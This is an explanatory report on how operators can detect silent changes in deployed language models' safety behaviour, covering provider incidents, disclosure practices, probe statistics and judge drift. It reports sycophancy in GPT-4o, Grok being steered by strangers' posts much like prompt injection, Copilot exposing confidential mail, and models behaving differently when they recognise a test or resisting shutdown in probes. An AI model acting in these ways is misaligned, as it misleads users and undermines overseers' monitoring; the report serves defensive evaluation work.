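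xAI says that Grok consequently followed earlier posts in a thread when it should have refused unsavoury requests. Strangers' posts could steer its replies, which is close to prompt injection. Refusals and resistance to injected text had therefore both weakened overnight without any change to the weights.

The published prompts would not have helped an outside observer. The programmer Simon Willison looked for the line about political correctness in their GitHub history and did not find it. xAI was copying prompts there by hand, so the public record and the running system could differ. An operator who relies on a provider's published prompt still needs probes to check what the system does.

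### Filters that change and filters that never ran

A provider can deliberately reduce refusals by changing a filter. Anthropic retrained the biology classifier that screens requests to its model Claude Fable 5 to block fewer harmless questions, and checked that it still generally caught harmful ones. Customers with borderline biology prompts in their probe sets could have seen a sharp drop in refusals on that topic and none elsewhere. Anthropic announced the change, so they could look up the reason.

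Another of Anthropic's filters had a far more serious fault, which a monitor for drift could not have found. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) takes the details from the company's risk report. In May 2025 Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A flag intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

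Anthropic later had a model screen every message people had sent over those eleven months. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from tests of the safeguards, and 62 came from neither. The known misuse is therefore small compared with the gap.

Since the filter was off from the first day, the fault caused no sudden or gradual change in the refusal rate on this traffic, and comparing any week with an earlier one would have shown nothing unusual. An operator can catch this kind of fault only with an absolute check, which means sending a request through every route to the model that the filter must block, and confirming that the request is blocked each time.

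A confidentiality fault reported in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat in early 2026 may or may not have been drift. Copilot Chat answers questions using a company's emails and documents, and administrators can set a policy to stop it using anything labelled confidential. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) explains that the policy failed for the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers reported the fault on 21 January, Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February, and a fix was reaching customers by 10 February. Microsoft did not state in its public notices when the fault began or how many customers it affected (TechInformed, 2026). Without earlier measurements, customers could not tell whether an update had broken the policy or it had never worked in those folders.

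Office365ITPros tested the repaired system by sending a confidential message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. A customer could repeat this test every week with little effort, using a labelled message in each folder, because a test message only in the inbox would have missed the January fault.

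### Serving faults and compression

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving infrastructure made its Claude models worse for some users. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error that started as a small jump and then grew. On 5 August, Anthropic's software began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in load balancing, which spreads traffic across machines, sent more requests to the wrong servers. The misrouted share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

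Routing was also "sticky", so a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server, while others said they had noticed nothing. The share of misrouted requests also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

A separate misconfiguration on 25 August sometimes gave high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, such as Thai characters in an English answer. In the same week, engineers rewrote the code that selects tokens and removed a workaround from December 2024 because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had been masking a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token from consideration. Whether this happened depended on batch size and on which operations had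 run just before, so the same prompt could work on the first try and fail on the second. Anthropic reports no effect on refusals from any of the three faults, but the dropped token could be the "Sorry" at the start of a refusal.

Users noticed the problem first and began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found their complaints hard to distinguish from normal feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints spiked on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change. On 17 September, 43 days after the routing error began, Anthropic declared the incident resolved in *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page.

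A refusal monitor might not have done better. Suppose the correct servers refuse 95% of harmful probes and the wrong ones refuse 80%. When 0.8% of traffic goes to the wrong servers, the average refusal rate falls by about a tenth of a percentage point. At the 16% peak it falls by 2.4 points, which is about one and a half standard errors in a comparison of two rounds of 400 probes and below the two-standard-error threshold used earlier. An attacker who opened ten new conversations in the worst hour would have had an 83% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, if each conversation was routed independently, and could then have stayed on it. An operator should therefore spread probes over many new sessions and also look for clusters of bad results, which the average hides.

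Compression can also change a model's behaviour. One form, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory and money. Abraham and Bucknall found that one hosting company, Together AI, serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a stated four-bit format, while Groq serves the same weights at an undisclosed precision. A customer who switches hosts may see an abrupt change in behaviour even though the model's name and weights are the same. A customer who stays may see the same change if the host switches to a cheaper format.

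### Small jumps that overlap

Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 looked from outside like a general decline, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives their dates. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which sets how long the model reasons before it answers. It reversed this on 7 April after complaints. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning on every later turn too, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had started. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. From 16 to 20 April, a line in the system prompt limited the text between tool calls to 25 words, which lowered the quality of the code.

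Each change affected different users at different times, and Anthropic says that the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". On a weekly chart of all users, these separate changes could easily have looked like one gradual decline.

Several weeks of internal testing had measured no regression from the prompt line. When Anthropic later removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. None of the three changes affected the API, so customers who probed the model there would have measured no change while Claude Code got worse. The reasoning bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a probe that opened a new session and closed it a minute later could not have triggered it.

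### Changes that build up

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch, each combining many small adjustments. In the April 2025 update, each adjustment had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they made the model sycophantic. Testing each adjustment separately can't reveal a combined effect like this. Losses too small to notice in any one release can also add up over several.

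For that update, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings had accumulated gradually, but their effect reached all users within two days. Training on user feedback causes gradual drift only if the provider keeps updating the model as feedback comes in.

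Memory can change behaviour between releases. OpenAI saw some cases in which stored information about a user made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Each user's memory grows at its own pace, so one account may drift a long way while the average hardly moves. Probes from a blank account will not detect this drift. An operator can keep a few test accounts that accumulate notes and documents at about the rate of a real customer's, and run the same probes from them. Retrieved documents can also cause abrupt changes, because one poisoned file can change the answer to every question for which it is retrieved.

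Shifting inputs can raise the number of incidents even if the system stays the same. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tests an agent based on Claude Sonnet on simulated office tasks. The paper uses "safety drift" to mean that steps within a single task look safe one by one but add up to a leak, not that behaviour changes over weeks. Its results still show a large difference between types of task, with all 100 runs of research and communication tasks labelled as ending in a violation, against 4 of 90 runs in system administration. A company that gave such an agent more communication work should therefore expect more violations. The labels are rough, since the classifier recorded that the agent had sent an email but could not check whether the agent had first removed the private data.

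### How much providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall call a change silent if it materially affects what users see and the provider does not publicly document it. In *Silent Updates* (August 2026), they scored nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven that host other companies' models. Abraham answered 29 questions about each model company using its public documents, its terms of service, archived pages from up to a year earlier and ordinary use of its API. A co-author then audited the evidence. The average score was 44% of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 out of 37, and Meta lowest, with 8.

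| What the provider offers | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| A changelog or release notes | 8 |
| A documented way to pin an exact version | 5 |
| Notes on behaviour changes in existing versions | 3 or 4 (the paper gives both) |
| Notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 |
| A list of which version each alias points to | 2 |
| A way to confirm that the served model is the one in the safety report | 0 |

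Companies announce new models and prices much more reliably than changes to models already in use. An operator who reads every changelog will therefore learn about many abrupt changes, but should not expect to hear that an existing model now refuses less. Chatbots are even harder to follow, because none of the seven companies that run both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated version the chatbot uses.

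These figures describe disclosure practices. They don't show what share of all changes went unannounced, because nobody outside the companies has the full list. Finding unannounced changes takes measurement, such as the hourly survey of 189 endpoints in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. A low score is not evidence of bad conduct, since a company may keep careful records without publishing them.

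Most of the nine publish safety results, but customers often can't tie them to a particular version. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main but does not link them to a dated API version such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. A customer who wants a baseline for refusals therefore has to measure one.

Contracts may complicate that, because six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broader clauses against building competing products. Cohere has the second-highest number of points, but its terms explicitly forbid using its service for benchmarking. A customer that checks its own chatbot with weekly probes is not competing with anyone, but getting the provider's written agreement would be sensible.

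### What a pinned version promises

A pinned version should protect a customer from new weights arriving under an old name. Abraham and Bucknall's review of the documentation, which they consulted in May 2026, shows that this protection depends on the exact name the customer uses. Anthropic says its aliases "update over time", while its full model identifiers refer to fixed snapshots. From the Claude 4.6 generation onwards, those identifiers no longer contain a date, so a customer can't tell from the name alone that it is fixed. Google's Vertex AI says its auto-updated alias always points to the latest stable model. Groq automatically redirects requests for some older Llama models to newer ones.

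A provider's promise to keep a pinned model unchanged covers little beyond the model itself. Usage policies apply to the whole service rather than to a particular version. Microsoft's Azure by default adds a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not apply, so refusals can differ between the two services even under the same model name. In August 2025, faulty routing led to worse answers for customers who asked for Claude Sonnet 4, and pinning the model would not have fixed the fault.

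Customers also have to trust the model name in the API's reply, because the provider writes it and none of the nine companies gives outsiders a way to check it against the weights, system prompt and filters in use. The hosting company Replicate comes closest to offering such a check. It identifies each deployment by a hash, a short code computed from the content, which changes if the content does. An evaluator who records the hash can later confirm that the files are identical.

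Pinned versions also expire. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September. A customer who has to move after a year on one version gets a year's worth of changes at once. Pinning is usually still worthwhile, because the customer knows the date of the change in advance.

### Rules for when to tell customers

Regulators already ask for disclosure after a "material" or "substantial" change but rarely define either word in terms of behaviour. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead:

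- A large shift in capability, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous ability would require a full re-evaluation.
- A measurable shift in answers to a large set of prompts would require updated documentation.
- Any change to a system prompt, filter, retrieval system, routing policy or set of tools would require a logged notice within a fixed period.

They also want legal protection for outsiders who benchmark models in good faith.

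The logged notices would probably help operators most, because they do not depend on anyone measuring behaviour correctly. A customer who saw a jump on 29 August 2025 and a notice of a routing change on the same day would immediately have suspected the routing change. The notices would not cover faults the provider doesn't know about, and a large provider might issue so many that customers stopped reading them.

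The behavioural triggers need thresholds, and Abraham and Bucknall offer some only as illustrations. They accept that a provider could tune its model to the reference tests while it drifts elsewhere, and they suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them private. Rotation makes slow change harder to detect, because results from different tests are hard to compare over time. The triggers would also need a fixed reference point. Without one, a series of small losses could each stay under the threshold, and the provider would never have to report the total.

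## Turning security behaviour into numbers that can be compared over time

Providers announce few changes to models already in use, so operators who want to detect them have to measure the models' behaviour. A single measurement is easy, but it is harder to measure in March and again in September so that the results differ only if the system has changed.

### From a behaviour to a rate

Draft guidance described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) divides automated testing into three stages: setting the objective and choosing tests, running them, and analysing the results. For a drift monitor, these stages break down into six steps. Suppose a bank wants to know how often its chatbot helps people break into someone else's account.

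1. Choose the behaviour and define a failure, here any answer that gives usable help.
2. Write a probe set, say 500 requests for such help in different words and settings.
3. Fix the settings, including the system prompt, temperature, tools and maximum answer length.
4. Send the probes on a schedule, some of them more than once, and store every answer.
5. Have a judge label each answer as a failure or not.
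6. Divide the failures by the number of answers, and calculate how far that rate could move by chance.

The definition of a failure can affect the measured failure rate more than drift does. In Larsen's tests, Llama 3.1 8B complied fully with 5.9% of harmful requests and partly with another 10.9%, so counting partial compliance as failure nearly triples the rate. Either definition works for tracking change, as long as the operator keeps using the same one.

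Some behaviours can be scored without a language model as the judge. If the operator plants an invented customer record in the test data, they can run a text search to check whether the chatbot leaked it. They can also check the log of tool calls to see whether an agent issued a refund. Refusals are harder to score, because a model can decline politely and then help anyway, so operators usually have another model read the answers.

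The test settings should match what customers get. Some testers set the temperature to zero so that answers vary less, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this because it changes the behaviour under test. It can also make gradual drift look abrupt. Suppose a system opens its reply to a probe with either a refusal or an agreement, and the probability of a refusal falls from 90% to 60% over six months. A monitor at temperature zero still records a refusal every time, because a refusal remains the more probable opening. When the probability drops below 50%, the monitor starts recording only agreements, and the operator looks for a recent cause of a change that began more than six months earlier.

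### Fixed probes and live traffic

A fixed probe set holds the inputs constant, but its 500 prompts cover very little of what customers and attackers write. Live traffic includes attacks that nobody at the bank has thought of, but results measured on it also change when the inputs drift. In the earlier example, input drift cut the refusal rate from 77.5% to 67%.

An operator can remove part of that effect by sorting live requests into categories, measuring the refusal rate in each, and combining the rates with fixed weights. If blatant and borderline requests each get half the weight, the combined rate in the example is 77.5% in both periods. The method depends on good categories, because if borderline requests become better disguised but stay in the same category, the rate still falls even if the model has not changed.

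Live traffic also makes labelling harder. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for when a fixed judge agrees less with people as the material it scores changes. Fixed probes reduce this problem because only the answers can change, but they do not remove it, as a study of Korean answers below shows.

A useful compromise is to remove personal details from a sample of real requests and use the requests as probes. These probes resemble what people send, and the operator can resend them unchanged.

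### How much a rate moves by chance

If each of n probes fails independently with probability p, the standard error of the measured failure rate is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With 500 probes and a true failure rate of 2%, the standard error is about 0.63 percentage points. An operator who runs these probes weekly would see 10 failures a week on average, but any number from 4 to 16 would be unremarkable.

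Suppose the measured rate rises from 2% one week to 2.5% the next. The difference between two weeks is noisier than either week alone, with a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the rise is little more than half a standard error. A system that never changed would show a rise at least this large more than one week in four. The operator would need about 13,800 independent probes in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a real change from 2% to 2.5% with a two-sided test at the 5% level.

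Sending the same probes every week makes changes easier to detect, because hard prompts tend to stay hard and easy ones easy. Miller therefore recommends comparing scores prompt by prompt instead of comparing the two weeks' averages. Under his formula, if the two weeks' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls by 29%, here from about 0.89 to 0.63 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports cases where this pairing can detect differences several times smaller than comparing averages can.

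### Why ten answers to one prompt are not ten probes

The bank could also get 500 answers by asking 50 prompts ten times each. If one prompt fails every time and the other 49 never do, the failure rate is again 2%, but it might have been zero if whoever wrote the probe set had chosen a different prompt in place of the failing one. As an estimate of how the chatbot handles requests of this kind, the result therefore has the standard error of 50 probes, about 2 points, rather than the 0.63 points the formula gives for 500.

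In most real cases, answers to related questions are partly dependent. Miller describes a correction called the clustered standard error, which accounts for the correlation between related answers. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one. Answers to paraphrased prompts are also correlated, since a model that falls for one version of a trick will often fall for another.

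Repeating prompts still reduces the noise from random variation in the answers. If the prompts' failure probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, asking each prompt twice cuts the variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. More repeats can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of prompts. Repeats are more useful for finding out which prompts the model now responds to differently. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0, Larsen found that a single answer matched the majority verdict for that prompt only 90% of the time.

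How much the choice of prompts matters depends on what the operator wants to claim. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions, and notes that the two need different estimates of uncertainty. If the operator only wants to know whether behaviour on a fixed set of probes has drifted, the usual formula can overstate the noise. For example, if 480 of 500 probes never fail and 20 fail half the time, the failure rate averages 2%, with a standard deviation of only about 0.45 percentage points across repeated runs.

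The operator therefore has a sensitive test for whether something changed, but the test does not show how widely. If the provider patches the one trick behind all ten failures in the 50-prompt example, the measured rate drops from 2% to zero. The change is real, but it may not affect any other request.

### Failures too rare to count

A failure that happens once in 100,000 requests happens ten times a day in a service that handles a million requests daily. A monitor that sends 500 probes a week would take nearly four years, on average, to record one. If the failure became ten times as common, it would still take about 20 weeks.

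A test with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. With no failures in 500 independent probes, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.6%. Even after a million trials without a failure, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) could report only that the rate lay between zero and 0.00053%. The number of probes needed for a given relative precision is inversely proportional to the failure rate. A standard error of one-tenth of the rate requires about 4,900 probes when the rate is 2% and about a million when it is 0.01%.

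In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to compare two secret tokens in a way that always takes the same time. A plain comparison is unsafe because its running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand attempts typically produced no failures from either the original or the fine-tuned model, so they could not tell whether the training had helped. Finding out by counting failures took a few hundred thousand attempts.

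The paper also describes a method that needs fewer samples because it makes the failure more common before measuring it. For each possible next token, the method takes the change in log-probability caused by safety training and reverses it, pushing the model past its original state. In the token example, 124 of 1,024 answers then failed. The method uses the token probabilities of those failures to calculate how quickly the failure rate falls as the push weakens, and from that it estimates the rate for the real model. Across 41 test cases, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000, but not to detect that a rate has doubled. The method also requires the full token probabilities of two versions of the model, so it suits providers and users of open-weight models but not customers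 who see only text.

That customer can get more from each probe by including borderline requests, which the system sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Suppose an update cuts the odds of refusal by 40% on every prompt. The change looks very different depending on where a prompt started:

| Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Answers needed per round for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
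| 99% | 98.3% | about 4,800 |
| 95% | 91.9% | about 1,000 |
| 60% | 47.4% | about 240 |

An update may affect some prompts more than others, so borderline probes cannot replace blatantly harmful ones. The borderline probes are an early indicator of drift, and the operator should report their results separately.

### A study that measured its own precision

Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, published in October 2026, adapts the method used to calibrate laboratory scales. Before relying on a scale, a laboratory weighs the same object twice, weighs objects of known mass, and then states the smallest difference the scale can detect. Kaplan did the equivalent with two small open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B, which answers directly.

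The probes fell into three groups. Thirty questions tested self-interest, meaning whether the model would turn down resources or access beyond what its task needed. Another thirty tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions came in six paraphrases. The last group was 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. A larger Llama model labelled the answers, and Kaplan calculated uncertainty by question instead of by paraphrase.

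Forty configurations, each a model with particular training and settings, answered every probe twice. Nothing changed between the two runs, so the true difference was zero. The measured rates on the self-interest probes typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, as expected by chance. It excluded zero in one comparison for the stop-or-modify questions and in none for harmful requests.

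When the judge rescored 600 answers, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. It contributed only 2 to 16% of the noise, and most of the rest came from the tested models' randomness. Kaplan concludes that more questions would improve precision more than a better judge would. Kaplan is right about precision, but a judge can also make the same mistake every time.

**Drift of known strength.** Kaplan then ran the probes on fine-tuned copies of both models, using the rising shares of harmful medical advice described earlier. Each copy had 6,000 training examples. The comparison was always with a copy trained only on correct answers, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. For Qwen, the share of self-interest probes with an acceptable answer fell as follows:

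| Harmful share of training answers | Fall with reasoning off (points) | Fall with reasoning on (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 15.0 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 30.4 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 36.1 | 8.7 |
| 100% | 42.9 | 12.1 |

With reasoning on, the model trained entirely on harmful advice refused 62% of the harmful requests, compared with 79% for the copy trained on correct advice.

Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as the drift that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. With reasoning on, Qwen gave acceptable self-interest answers about 95% of the time, and the test could detect a fall of about 3 points. For Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama, whose answers varied more, the smallest detectable fall was 6.5 to 11 points. The 4.7-point fall in the table was therefore too small to establish.

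The harmful requests, which matter most to an operator watching refusals, had the worst resolution, at 11 to 23 points. Precision improves with the square root of the number of questions. In a comparison where 35 questions could detect a 14.7-point fall, detecting a 5-point fall would take about 300.

Differences between servers add further noise when a system is tracked over time. Readings of the same unmodified model on different server instances varied by up to about 3 points, and in one comparison the interval excluded zero. That apparent drift almost vanished when Kaplan excluded answers based on a misreading of the question. Someone monitoring a hosted service each week cannot rerun last month's version on last month's servers, whereas a laboratory can run both versions on one machine. The monitor's operator should therefore estimate noise from runs on different days, during a period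 with no known changes, as well as from two runs in the same hour.

A single overall score can miss drift in particular kinds of behaviour. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested Qwen on seven kinds of behaviour, using 282 probes. After training on harmful advice, the overall score fell by only 2.6 points, with an interval from a fall of 8.2 to a rise of 2.4. But acceptable self-interest answers fell by about 18 points, and acceptance of being stopped fell by about 16, though the second fall was only borderline. The overall score weights the seven kinds equally, so a fall in one lowers it by only a seventh as much, and random rises in the others can offset some of that.

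Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found the same weakness when simulating mild drift confined to one topic. A monitor of the pooled score never detected the drift at any of three sampling rates, while a monitor that tracked topics separately did. With separate scores, though, some will move by chance. When Kaplan wrote new questions for the two kinds of behaviour that had stood out, the fall in self-interest answers shrank from 18 points to 12. An operator who notices one bad category among twenty should also confirm it with fresh answers, and the alarm rule has to allow for the number of categories.

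These figures come from two small models. They show how to calibrate a monitor, but an operator has to measure the precision of its own monitor.

### Whether a judge's errors cancel out

Kaplan argues that a drift monitor does not need an especially capable judge, because errors the judge makes both before and after a change cancel in the comparison. This argument assumes that the judge's errors stay the same when the model's answers change, but a study published a month later found that the errors changed too.

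Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. They trained it three times with different random seeds. Before and after training, they gave the model 291 harmful requests in each language and used a safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, to label the answers. The share of Korean answers flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%. The English share showed no detectable change, so an operator who tested only in English would have missed the rise. The Korean rise was about as large when the training data contained no Korean.

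Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from one of the training runs, without knowing which version of the model had written them. The classifier had measured a rise of 14.1 points on that run. The readers' marks gave rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, roughly 40 to 75% of the classifier's figure. One of the researchers also read Korean answers and marked more of them unsafe after fine-tuning, but the increase was too small to rule out chance.

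The classifier had not changed, but it raised false alarms more often on the fine-tuned model's answers. In one reading, the researcher marked 148 of the original model's answers as safe, and the classifier flagged 3 of them (2%). Of 135 safe answers from the fine-tuned model, it flagged 9 (7%).

The classifier also flagged more of the Korean answers to harmless prompts after fine-tuning, by 5.5 percentage points. If all of these extra flags were false alarms, subtracting them would reduce the average rise on harmful requests over the three runs from 12.7 points to 7.2. This correction is rough, because nobody read the answers to the harmless prompts and those prompts were written to look dangerous.

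Replacing the classifier would not have solved the problem. Qwen3Guard agreed with 24 of 30 human labels in Korean, exactly the team's minimum of 80%, while three alternatives agreed with 18 to 22, though with so few labels the gap between 22 and 24 could be chance. Human readers are not a perfect standard either. When the team repeated the experiment on IBM's Granite 4.1, the classifier measured a rise from 19% to 40%, but only two of four readers detected any rise.

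Nikkumbh and colleagues advise testing in every language the system serves, scoring harmless prompts with the same classifier, and having a native speaker read a sample without knowing which version produced it. They studied fine-tuning by a model's users, but a provider's update that changes how a model writes could mislead a classifier in the same way.

A change in the style of a model's answers could also hide a real weakening. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that a change in style alone could raise a judge's miss rate for harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points. Suppose a system fails on 10% of probes and the judge misses 5% of those failures, so the measured failure rate is 9.5%. If an update raises the true rate to 13% but also changes the style so that the judge misses 29% of failures, the measured rate falls to 9.2%.

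Even when a judge's error rates stay constant, its false alarms can hide a change in a low failure rate. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a judge with human labels on 500 answers and found that it wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe answers but missed only 3 of 186 unsafe ones. With those error rates, a system that truly fails 2% of the time would have a measured failure rate of 15.4%, mostly from false alarms. If the true rate doubled to 4%, the measured rate would rise only to 17.1%. With 500 probes in each round, that rise is less than one standard error of the difference between rounds. With a perfect judge, the rise would be nearly two standard errors.

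*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that unfamiliar attacks and models can reduce the accuracy of safety judges to close to chance. Its human labellers read only answers that another judge had already marked harmful, so the result applies to difficult cases, not ordinary traffic. But answers to jailbreak probes are often difficult cases, so an operator should check the judge on those in particular.

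### When the judge changes

A judge model that runs on another company's servers can change without notice, as can the system it monitors. A rise in measured failures may therefore come from a change in either one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of model versions as essay markers. In every pair, the newer version was harsher or more lenient than the older one, but the direction varied between pairs, so an operator cannot apply a standard correction.

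Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, show that a change in a judge's average strictness is the easiest problem to fix. They had older and newer versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. When all scores move up or down together, the operator can recalibrate. When the new version ranks the answers differently, no adjustment to the old scores will reproduce the new ones, so the operator has to rescore the answers. The new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it wrote a different, specific justification for each. In a drift monitor, such a judge would show almost no change even if the monitored model's behaviour had shifted. Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on about 200 calls before relying on it. The test should use the kind of material the operator needs scored, because the same Mistral version worked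 properly on code reviews.

Li's solution is to have the current judge regularly rescore an anchor set, a fixed collection of old answers with human labels. Changes in the monitored system cannot affect these answers, so a change in their scores must come from the judge. When Li replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another as judge, scores rose by only a few hundredths on a scale from 0 to 1. On one dataset, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 simulated runs when it used 200 anchors and rescored one for every five new answers. With 50 anchors and one rescored for every twenty new answers, it succeeded in only 4 of 60. Li's judges scored helpfulness and summaries, so an operator would need to find out how many anchors a refusal monitor needs.

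Running an open-weight judge on the operator's own machines avoids silent updates to the judge. Storing every answer makes it much easier to replace the judge deliberately, because the operator can relabel the old answers with the new judge, so all the labels in the series come from one judge.

### Probes that leak, age or miss the change

If probes get into a model's training data, the model may learn to refuse those prompts without becoming safer in general. The measured failure rate then falls, which can hide a decline in safety on other prompts. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, a testing programme that NIST announced in July 2026 keeps its datasets from developers for this reason. An operator has less protection, because the provider receives every probe. The risk is highest for public sets such as HarmBench and lower for privately written probes, especially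 if the contract forbids training on customers' prompts.

Probes also become outdated. A jailbreak from 2024 that every current model refuses will give the same result every week, even if the model's responses to newer attacks change. New probes restore coverage, but the operator then needs a way to make the old and new results comparable.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that submitting harmful queries to proprietary models frequently led to suspended accounts. Operators should agree their testing with the provider first. They should also count blocked requests and error messages separately from refusals, because a suspended account could otherwise look like a refusal rate of 100%.

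Some changes affect behaviour that the probes never trigger. *Evaluation Blindness* defines its title as a state in which a system is failing while every measurement in use looks normal. In one case it cites, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five measuring periods while the variety of the outputs shrank 6.5-fold. The accuracy score could not reveal this loss, which a measure of variety would have shown immediately.

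Tests that use single questions and answers can miss a great deal. Kaplan cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API model name and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Kaplan also cites MacDiarmid and colleagues, who gave a misaligned model further safety training on chat prompts. The model then looked well behaved in chat tests but still misbehaved as an agent. Models may also act differently when they recognise a test.

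An operator can choose probes by listing the features of the deployed system that a short chat does not use. The bank's chatbot might remember earlier sessions, read uploaded documents and look up accounts. Each feature needs probes that use it, such as a thirty-turn conversation or an uploaded statement with a hidden instruction. These probes cost more to run, so the bank might send short ones every day and long ones every week. It would then take longer to detect changes that appear only in long conversations.

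## Testing whether the model behind an API has been changed

Measuring a refusal rate takes hundreds of harmful prompts and a judge to label the answers. Checking whether the served model has changed since the last measurement takes less work, so an operator can do it much more often. If the model is the same, the old refusal rate should still apply to the same requests; otherwise, the operator needs to run the full probe set again.

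How often people test an API depends on the price of each check. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that DailyBench, a public project that ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Newer tests need only very short answers, and the cheapest costs a few cents a year.

### The null hypothesis and the two errors

The operator sends the same prompts at two times and collects a batch of answers each time. For each prompt, P is the distribution of answers at the earlier time and Q is the distribution at the later time. The null hypothesis is that P = Q for every prompt, so any difference between the batches is due to chance. The alternative is that P and Q differ for at least one prompt.

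A test can raise a false alarm (a false positive, or type I error) or miss a real change (a false negative, or type II error). The test's power is its probability of catching a real change, and the significance level caps the false positive rate of a single test. The customary 5% level is far too loose for hourly monitoring because it would produce about 438 false alarms a year on a model that never changed. A 1% level would still produce about 88.

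Several of the methods below use a permutation test to estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. The software pools the two batches of answers, splits the pool at random into two new groups and measures the difference between them. It repeats this many times. If nothing has changed, the real split into "before" and "after" is equivalent to a random split. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.003.

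### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a practical black-box test for language models. The user sends 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collects about ten answers to each, sampled at temperature 1 and cut off at 50 tokens.

Two 50-token answers are almost never identical, even from the same model, so counting exact matches reveals little. The test instead scores the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It adds the average similarity within each batch and subtracts twice the average similarity between the batches. The expected result is zero if both batches come from the same distribution, and positive if answers resemble their own batch more than the other one.

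In simulations at the 5% significance level, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that had been compressed or watermarked. It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which changes the outputs very little. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on computer code and tested it on the Wikipedia prompts. After one pass through the training data, the test detected the change more than half the time. Prompts used for monitoring therefore need not match the subject of an update, because training on one subject usually changes a model's answers about others.

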